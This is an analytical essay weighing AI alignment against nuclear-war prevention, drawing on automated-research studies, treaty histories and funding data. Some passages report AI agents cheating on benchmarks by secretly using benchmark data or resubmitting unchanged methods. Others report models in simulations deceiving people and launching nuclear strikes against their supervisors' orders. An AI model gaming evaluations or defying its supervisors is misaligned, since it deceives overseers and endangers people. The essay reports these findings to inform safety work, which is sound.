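| Time between the jump and the deadline | Output before the jump | Output after it | Share done before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 month | 300 | 417 | 42% |
| 1 year | 300 | 5,000 | 6% |
| 3 years | 300 | 15,000 | 2% |

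Delays also limit how much a fifty-fold increase can achieve. Suppose a project takes 90 months of research and 10 months of waiting for governments to make decisions. AI cuts the research to 1.8 months but doesn't shorten the wait, so the project takes 11.8 months, which is only about 8.5 times faster. Doing five months of the research today would bring the finish forward by three days, whereas getting through five months of the waiting today would bring it forward by the full five months.

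Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into it when Claude began producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

Hours spent on literature searches, programming, standard experiments and small variations on known methods therefore lose most of their value. Hours spent negotiating, training officials or observing a system over several years keep most of theirs. So do hours spent working out which questions matter, at least until AI does that well too, because a mistake could misdirect fifty times as much labour.

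Ord's case for growth is weaker in this example. If an hour of recruiting brings in a hundred hours of routine research after the jump, AI could by then do the same research for what two hours cost today. A recruit who can judge AI's work, or negotiate with a foreign government, would be worth far more. Saving money becomes more attractive, because a salary saved for three years would buy fifty times as much routine research. But the funder would still need enough time to use the results.

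### Nuclear risk cannot wait

A nuclear war could happen in any year, including the years before AI can help prevent one. If the annual risk during the transition is 0.5 to 1 percent, which is a reasonable range, the chance of a nuclear war during a three-year wait is about 1.5 to 3 percent. A measure that halved the annual risk would cut that chance by about half if governments adopted it now, but would not reduce it at all if they waited three years.

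Some work on preventing nuclear war probably can't be left to later AI. Diplomats need years to agree on a treaty, and armed forces need time to learn new procedures. Leaders may also be least willing to trust advice from an AI system, especially a rival's, when their country's survival is at stake.

Not every nuclear project is urgent. A five-year study of how soot rises from burning cities would reduce the risk only if it changed what governments did, and AI might soon do most of the analysis in weeks. Engineers could also leave AI some of the work of designing instruments to count warheads. Persuading governments to let inspectors use those instruments could take years however quickly they are designed, so starting the diplomacy early saves more time than starting the engineering early.

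### Alignment can wait only in part

Researchers can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because building one is the task, so they can only leave work to less capable AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this might work. Researchers first build AI agents that can run experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. The agents then help gather evidence about whether the next, more capable generation is safe. Each generation does the same for its successor, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

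The plan depends on having enough time between the first useful agents and superintelligence, but those agents can shorten that time by speeding up the development of superintelligence. Suppose that, at today's pace, developers need four more years to build it and alignment researchers need ten more to learn how to make it safe. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence will still come first, in about five months, while the alignment research will take a year.

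Cheap AI labour would solve this problem only if it helped alignment much more than development, or if developers held back. Otherwise, people would have to do more than six of the ten years' work before the speed-up began. Early alignment research is worth more in a race like this than the drug example suggests, because AI would not have a long period afterwards in which to redo it.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite imbalance. Developers can usually measure whether a system has become more capable, so they can test a change and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the powerful system.

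### How near cheap research labour is

AI can already do some alignment research cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small language models. The problems included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on several benchmarks and built on one another's results.

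The best method for each of the ten problems also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the problems, after working on them for up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

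Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The agents saved much less per project than their hourly rates suggest, because they worked for many more hours. They cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person. But five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing needed for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

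The experiment also depended on people to prevent cheating. They chose the benchmarks, hid some of the tests and set up automatic checks of the agents' code. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents, for example, had secretly used benchmark data or resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance.

The same model did badly when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model fees to write a paper on each question, plus paid computing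 for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses much like the authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

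A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Together, the two experiments suggest that cheap research labour is available for problems with a good automatic test, but as of mid-2026 was not yet available for problems where researchers must decide what would count as an answer.

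#### Evidence from inside Anthropic

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

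A share of tasks does not measure how much faster the research goes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying that question with access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

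Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this estimate very weak evidence.

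Doubling the pace of development is much less than multiplying research output by fifty. People still limit the pace of work in many places. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

The pace could still increase quickly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, though she presents this only as a naive extrapolation. If something like that happened, AI might have only months to do alignment research before superintelligence arrived.

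Companies would also have to use the cheap labour for safety. Mint reports that in one week in July, Anthropic gave about 6 percent of its research computing to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for AI-driven research. If those shares stayed the same, most of the extra labour would go into making AI more capable.

### Checking research done by AI

Even with enough time and computing power, people need to know whether the AI's research is right. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer looks like. People also make systematic errors when judging some fuzzy tasks. An AI that learns from human approval may then produce convincing work that contains the errors people are least likely to notice, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

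Deciding whether a new system is safe is a task of this kind, partly because researchers have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 3,125 if the tests are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 5 if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Agents with the same training are more likely to share mistakes, and a large volume of AI research could make the connections between pieces of evidence harder to spot.

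In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken judgement that a superintelligence is safe could lead to its release before anyone notices. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI reliable at these tasks. One is to train it on work that people can check and test whether it also performs well on work they cannot. The other is scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising work too difficult to judge directly, for example by breaking it into smaller parts. They expect both to face new difficulties in automated alignment research.

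People cannot leave all alignment research to the AI agents whose work it is supposed to check. They need some trustworthy methods before they hand over the important judgements, and AI can help develop those methods only where people can still tell whether it has succeeded. This part of alignment research therefore needs work now, by the same test that shows nuclear risk is urgent.

Deferral weakens the case for only some of today's alignment work. Funders have less reason to pay people to search for better training methods against a known failure with good benchmarks, since AI agents can already do much of that. They have more reason to pay people to build the benchmarks, find failures that nobody has measured, and work out when to believe an AI's safety research. Someone who expects several years between AI that can do research well and superintelligence can leave more to the AI than someone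 who expects a few months. Either way, a plan to spend everything on preventing nuclear war and leave alignment to AGI would need someone to do this preparatory work first.

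## Why cheaper intelligence does not by itself produce agreements

AI could do a great deal to help rival states find terms that both prefer to having no deal. It could do less to meet the other requirements of an agreement: each side must be able to check that the other is complying, something must hold them to their promises when circumstances change, and each government must win consent at home. People who put alignment first often treat the whole agreement as a problem that a clever enough mind could solve, and expect an aligned superintelligence to take over much of the work of keeping the peace.

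### Four parts of an agreement

Suppose two states are negotiating over missile numbers and inspections. One puts 80 percent of its concern on missile numbers and 20 percent on inspections, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 percent of what it wants. If each gives way on the issue it cares about less, each gets 80 percent. A mediator who knew both sets of priorities would see this trade. With fifty issues, an AI system might find trades that a human team would miss. But a state that admits it cares little about inspections can ask for less in return for conceding on them, so it has a reason to mislead any mediator, human or AI.

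Verification is partly a technical problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off. However, inspectors could use the detector only because the Soviet Union let them stand next to its missiles.

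AI could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but they would still need the host country's permission. Suppose one of 100 sites hides banned missiles and a treaty allows ten visits. Inspectors who choose at random have a 10 percent chance of finding the missiles. If AI analysis of satellite images narrowed the search to 20 sites that included the right one, they would have a 50 percent chance. If the host country refused all visits, they could only suspect that one of the 20 held missiles.

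An agreement to limit AI would be harder to check than one to limit missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

The difficulty of binding states to an agreement is the commitment problem that makes preventive war possible. Faster detection of cheating can help. Suppose a state gains 1 unit of benefit for every month its cheating goes unnoticed, then loses 6 when the other side responds. If discovery takes a year, the state gains 12 and loses 6, so it comes out 6 ahead. If AI cuts discovery to two months, it gains only 2 and ends up 4 behind. But this works only while the other side can still respond. If the cheater could gain an unbeatable lead within two months, its rival would still find out too late.

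Domestic support for an agreement depends on legislators, generals, allies and sometimes voters. AI can write their briefings and answer their questions, which may persuade people who misunderstood the agreement. It will do less to persuade a senator who gains votes by opposing the president, or a general who would lose a weapon he wants to keep.

### How long four treaties took

Four nuclear treaties give some idea of which parts of reaching an agreement take the most time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. SALT I, a pair of agreements, set the first limits on American and Soviet strategic missiles and missile defences. The INF Treaty eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and New START capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each.

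| Treaty and year of signature | From first talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | Means of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Nearly 3 years, counted from the first American draft | 20 months | International inspectors |
| SALT I, 1972 | 2.5 years | 4 months | Mainly satellites |
| INF, 1987 | 6 years | 6 months | Inspectors at bases and factories |
| New START, 2010 | 11 months | 10 months | Inspections and exchanges of data |

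The INF talks took longest, although the main terms were available from the start. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the missiles he planned to send to Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The treaty he signed with Mikhail Gorbachev six years later rested on much the same exchange. In between, the Soviet delegation walked out when American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and the talks stopped for about 16 months. Gorbachev later insisted that any deal limit American missile defence, then dropped the demand in February 1987. He also accepted the kind of inspections on Soviet soil that earlier leaders had refused. An AI adviser might have recommended the final terms in 1981, but Reagan had already proposed much the same ones.

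Politics also delayed the NPT. The Soviet Union would not agree to it while the United States was considering a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. In August 1967 the two countries presented identical drafts with the article on inspections still blank, partly because some of America's European allies objected to outside inspectors in their nuclear industries. The treaty took effect in 1970, but members of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not settle on a model inspection agreement until early 1971. Some of that time went to design work, which better analysis could have shortened.

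The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce the SALT talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks opened 15 months later. The negotiators avoided a dispute over inspectors by relying on satellites, which could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. SALT I's limits on offensive weapons covered only launchers, so better verification technology might have allowed a stronger agreement.

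New START was much quicker to negotiate, partly because the two sides could reuse definitions and inspection methods from an earlier treaty. Winning the Senate's consent took almost as long as the negotiation. The Obama administration promised more money for the American nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. In 2021, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years within two weeks of Biden's taking office.

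Better analysis would probably have saved months on some of these treaties, mostly in designing inspections and drafting text. The longer delays came from governments that did not yet want the deal or did not trust the other side. The four cases are also a favourable sample because they exclude negotiations that never produced a treaty.

### A deal before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only at a certain time, however good the negotiators are. Suppose two states are racing to build superintelligence and the winner will control everything. One has a 20 percent chance of winning and the other 80 percent. Each values a share s of the total at √s, so the first tenth is worth more to it than the last tenth.

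For the weaker state, a sure 20 percent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a 20 percent chance of everything. For the stronger state, a sure 80 percent is worth about 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an 80 percent chance of everything. Both do better if they sign a deal now that divides the total 20 to 80.

The two states could also agree on any other split that gives the weaker one between 4 and 36 percent. A state with a chance p of winning everything values the race at p, so it prefers any sure share larger than p². The weaker state will therefore accept anything above 4 percent, and the stronger state will accept anything above 64 percent, which leaves up to 36 percent for the weaker state.

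Now suppose that AI forecasts improve and both sides learn that the leader has a 99 percent chance of winning. The leader will then insist on at least 98 percent, leaving its rival about 2 percent at most. A side that is certain to win has no reason to give up anything. The better forecasts have ruled out a bargain that both sides would have preferred when they knew less.

Better information can also make a deal possible. If each state thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 percent, and no division will satisfy both. If shared analysis convinced them the race was even, each would accept anything above 25 percent. AI advice would therefore help most while both sides were too confident, and could do harm once the outcome became clear.

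The square-root assumption fits wealth better than power. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that many people and institutions want power for its own sake and might not settle for a share of AI's material benefits. He therefore recommends agreements to share power as well. If a leader values each extra percent of power as much as the last, a guaranteed 20 percent is worth no more than a 20 percent chance of all of it, and the only gain from a deal is avoiding the losses from conflict.

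Signing a deal early also does not bind the eventual winner. In the example, the winner gets 0.89 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it. A deal would last longer if each side gave the other something it could not easily take back. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no single actor can control advanced AI. This would be much harder between the United States and China, since the United States restricts the advanced chips China can buy.

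### The case that AI would make agreements possible

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the most promising uses of AI are arms inspections, automated negotiation, and tools that help citizens hold leaders to account. He also discusses AI arbiters that could enforce treaties.

An AI inspector could let a state prove one fact without revealing related secrets. A government might allow a system into a weapons laboratory if it reported only whether the laboratory was breaking the treaty and both sides then erased its memory. Human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen. Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes spying that reveals a rival's progress, which could reduce dangerous misjudgements, from spying that steals the technology.

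Automated negotiators could keep each state's priorities confidential while searching for a deal based on all of them. Cotton-Barratt thinks they might settle some disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, because many of these things are only hard to divide and a wider search could find a trade. The negotiators could also test thousands of drafts before a minister had to commit to one.

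An AI arbiter would address the commitment problem directly. If both states understood how it worked and gave it enough power to enforce agreements, it could hold the stronger state to its word where no higher authority now exists. For example, it might control a pool of computing power and release each state's share only while that state complied. Tools for democratic accountability could address the problem of domestic consent and make it harder for a leader to start a war that would benefit him but ruin his country.

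MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI might eventually give people unprecedented tools for coordination and cooperation. They want developers to build and test deal-making tools before AI begins to accelerate research. If such tools made trades easy to find and enforce, governments could reach agreements that are impractical today.

This case is a good argument that intelligence can be useful in politics, but a weaker one for putting off diplomacy, because states would have to trust every one of these tools. A neutron detector is simple enough for both sides to take apart and check, but a large AI model is too complex for that. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A state that supplied an AI inspector could have trained it to overlook certain things or to remember what it saw.

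An arbiter with real power over enforcement would also have to be aligned, since two governments would be giving it authority that neither could take back alone. Simulations give some reason to hesitate. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. In simulated settings, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. An earlier study by Rivera and colleagues found that all five models it tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common. Neither study tested mediation or treaty inspection, and newer models may behave better, but states would want strong evidence of that before giving any model power over a treaty.

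### Why the tools may come too late

Cotton-Barratt himself expects the danger to increase before such tools are strong and trusted enough to work, and says AI arbiters in particular are a long way off. An AI that can negotiate arms treaties can probably speed up weapons research too. That research can begin as soon as the system works, but rivals won't trust it to negotiate until it has a record of good results. If rivals wanted to see ten successful inspections before relying on an AI inspector, and carried out two a year, they would wait five years.

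Work on these tools could still shorten the dangerous period. Governments could start with low-stakes uses, so that some trust would already exist when AI became capable enough for more important ones.

The rest of the political system may be slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of progress happening in a decade. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If technology sped up but people did not, they calculate, it would be as if everyone were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a fixed schedule, they note that in 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' notice.

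Treaties would face the same mismatch. New START took about 21 months from the first round of talks to entry into force, and the INF Treaty took six and a half years. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, about 17 and 65 years of ordinary change would happen in those periods. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's related warning that AI may have advanced by the time negotiators agree on how to limit it. AI could draft a new version of a treaty every week, but two governments would still have to accept it.

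### The US-China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 the two governments added AI to their regular trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, President Trump and President Xi ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

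The two governments' official texts, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe this in almost the same words. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but the Chinese text did not use it.

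The presidents' own remarks differed more. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in command. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

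That understanding is broader than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is largely Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had spoken of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major military action.

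It is unclear whether the officials' exchange took place as planned. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the September session and that both sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen that month, but a conversation between leaders does not settle how an incident channel will work.

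The governments' public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people involved in the negotiations, listed questions for the November session, including which risks count as major, how quickly each side must report a model that escapes control, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

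AI could draft good answers to most of these questions in an afternoon, but acting on them is harder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and probably appoint technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in the same article that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. One reason he gave is that China is still close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Uncertainty about the winner made a deal easier in the bargaining example, but here it may also encourage both sides to keep racing.

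Even a narrow communication channel could be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the danger of AI agents breaking into one country's critical infrastructure and appearing to be a deliberate attack by the other. A prompt call explaining the incident could prevent a dangerous mistake if the other government believed it. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

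The two countries' armed forces have had a similar experience with a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing disclosed after the September summit. Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But differing views within the US administration had slowed work on the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

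## What extra money and people can achieve on each side

A foundation can pay for studies, meetings and training that officials draw on when they decide to act, but it cannot make the US and Chinese governments staff a communication channel for AI incidents. It can also pay for alignment research, which AI companies may or may not use.

Suppose that misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nuclear war has a 1 percent chance. The best unfunded AI project costs $1 million and would cut the AI risk by one part in 10,000, or 0.001 percentage points. The best unfunded nuclear project costs the same and would cut the nuclear risk by one part in 500, or 0.002 points. The nuclear project would therefore reduce risk twice as much for the same money, even though the nuclear risk is a tenth as large. Once someone has funded it, the next nuclear project may be worse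 than the AI one.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, faced this question when the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work. Founders Pledge estimated that the field would be short by more than $7 million. It wanted an expert to study the field's finances before donors covered the shortfall, because the money would do more good elsewhere if no important project was in danger.

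### Money and staff

Philanthropic funding for work on nuclear issues fell sharply around 2020. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a prediction market question, lists yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map database. Funding rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Measuring from the 2018 peak exaggerates the decline, but the 2021 total was still 41 percent below the 2016 total.

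MacArthur announced its withdrawal in 2021. It gave civil society groups $100 million between 2015 and 2020, about $17 million a year, and then gave a final $30 million from 2021 to 2023, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Other foundations had left long before. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994.

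New money has replaced part of the loss. In April 2025 a group of funders promised up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, already the field's largest private funder, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur used to give.

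The consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8 percent of them by value. An organisation that raises money for this work judged those proposals promising. Still, with so few applications funded, the best rejected project is unlikely to be much worse than the weakest funded one.

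AI safety grew while nuclear funding shrank. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 400 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. Of the people counted for 2025, about 110 work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 for government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States. The other 860 or so work for nonprofits, universities and smaller companies.

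These numbers are rough. The lists include Apart Research twice. Readers objected that they leave out many academics who do such work without calling it AI safety, and that they count whole institutes where only some staff work on the subject. For nuclear work, the evidence about staff is only descriptive. Persbo and Seyle write that few new people or ideas have been entering the field.

If each of the 860 costs $100,000 a year, which is a guess, their work costs $86 million a year, about three times the nuclear grants recorded for 2021. Some of that money comes from universities and investors, so private giving would be smaller. But one research nonprofit, FAR.AI, has raised over $30 million, more than the 2021 nuclear total, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, though it may spend the money over several years.

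AI safety is short of people as well as money. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders updated in 2026, describes a fund that has historically given about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 small grants. The fund's staff all worked part-time, adding up to about one full-time post, and it was still looking for new leadership in April 2026. Another person who could judge applications might help a fund like that more than another million dollars.

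Government and company spending should be counted separately from private grants. The nine nuclear powers spent $119 billion on their nuclear arsenals in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before, according to Common Dreams' *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners* (2026), an opinion piece. Governments also pay for diplomats, inspectors and safer storage, and AI companies pay for much of their own safety research. A private grant in either field does most of its good by changing how these larger budgets are used. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

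### What nuclear policies might do to the risk

Williams and colleagues' survey for the Forecasting Research Institute also gives the best available estimates of what nuclear policies would achieve. Respondents estimated how much each of six policies would cut the risk of at least 10 million nuclear deaths before 2045. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit working towards it.

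The two clear favourites were a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews. The network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk securely, two or more at a time, even after an attack had damaged ordinary lines. In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways that a false alarm, a malfunction or a human error could lead it to use nuclear weapons, and plan how to prevent this.

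The table gives median answers. The two adoption columns show the chance without the money and then with it.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
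| Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Treaty to end production of bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |

The median expert thought that all six measures together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 percent. But a donor can only raise the chance that governments adopt one of them.

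Multiplying that increase by the policy's effect gives a rough value for the $500 million. By the experts' estimates, the money makes the communications network 10 percentage points more likely, and the network would cut the risk by 25 percent, so the expected cut is 2.5 percent. The money makes failsafe reviews 15 points more likely, and they would cut the risk by 20 percent, so the expected cut is 3 percent. Failsafe reviews have the slightly larger expected cut, despite being less effective, because the money does more to get them adopted. By the superforecasters' estimates, the network's expected cut is much larger, at 1.2 percent against 0.3 percent for failsafe reviews.

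The two groups also start from different estimates of the risk. The experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 percent, so a cut of 2.5 percent lowers it by 0.125 percentage points. The superforecasters put it at 1 percent, so a cut of 1.2 percent lowers it by 0.012 points. By the experts' estimates, the same $500 million spent on the network therefore reduces the risk about ten times as much as it does by the superforecasters'.

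Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because most of a policy's benefit may come from preventing wars far larger than their 10-million threshold. Also, $500 million is about 18 times all the private nuclear grants recorded for 2021, so an average over that sum is weak evidence of what the next $1 million would do.

#### How far to trust the estimates

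The experts' estimates varied widely. For the communications network, the middle half ranged from a 10 to a 51 percent cut in risk. More experienced experts tended to expect less from the policies. Some respondents pointed out that states have left existing hotlines unanswered, and that failsafe reviews deal with accidents, which they considered a small part of the danger.

The respondents came mostly from universities and think tanks, and disproportionately from the United States and Western Europe. Few were from Eastern Europe or East Asia, although Russia, China and North Korea would all have to join the network. The list of policies also leaned towards restraint, although some experts believe stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

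Asking what would happen if governments adopted a policy can also mislead, because the conditions that lead them to adopt it may affect the outcome too. If nine nuclear-armed states agreed on a shared network, they would probably already be getting on better, so some of the 25 percent may reflect better relations rather than the network.

Nobody can check the answers later, either. If the network cut the risk from 5 percent to 3.75 percent, the most likely outcome by 2045 would be no catastrophe with or without it. So the survey is better for comparing policies than for estimating how much each would reduce the risk. When Williams and colleagues asked where the $500 million should go, at least 60 percent of both groups put the network and failsafe reviews among their top three of nine options. That agreement deserves more weight than the estimated 25 percent reduction in risk.

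Policies aimed at one pair of rivals usually ranked lower, but a regular high-level dialogue between the United States and China was an exception. Only ten experts assessed it. They thought it would cut the risk by 25 percent and gave it a 45 percent chance of adoption, rising to 55 percent with funding.

### Measures for AI in nuclear forces

Perry World House has launched a project to find measures that would reduce AI-related nuclear risks. It received $385,000, one of the consortium's first grants, to study confidence-building measures between the United States and China, steps that let rivals show each other that they are not preparing an attack. The project looks for measures that governments could take soon and others that would take longer.

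It starts from the premise that interest in AI safety is one of the few sources of momentum left. Treaties between two superpowers are a poor model for three large nuclear powers, and the disputes that could lead to war look too hard to settle. Governments want to talk about AI, but they have not formally committed to keeping algorithms from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

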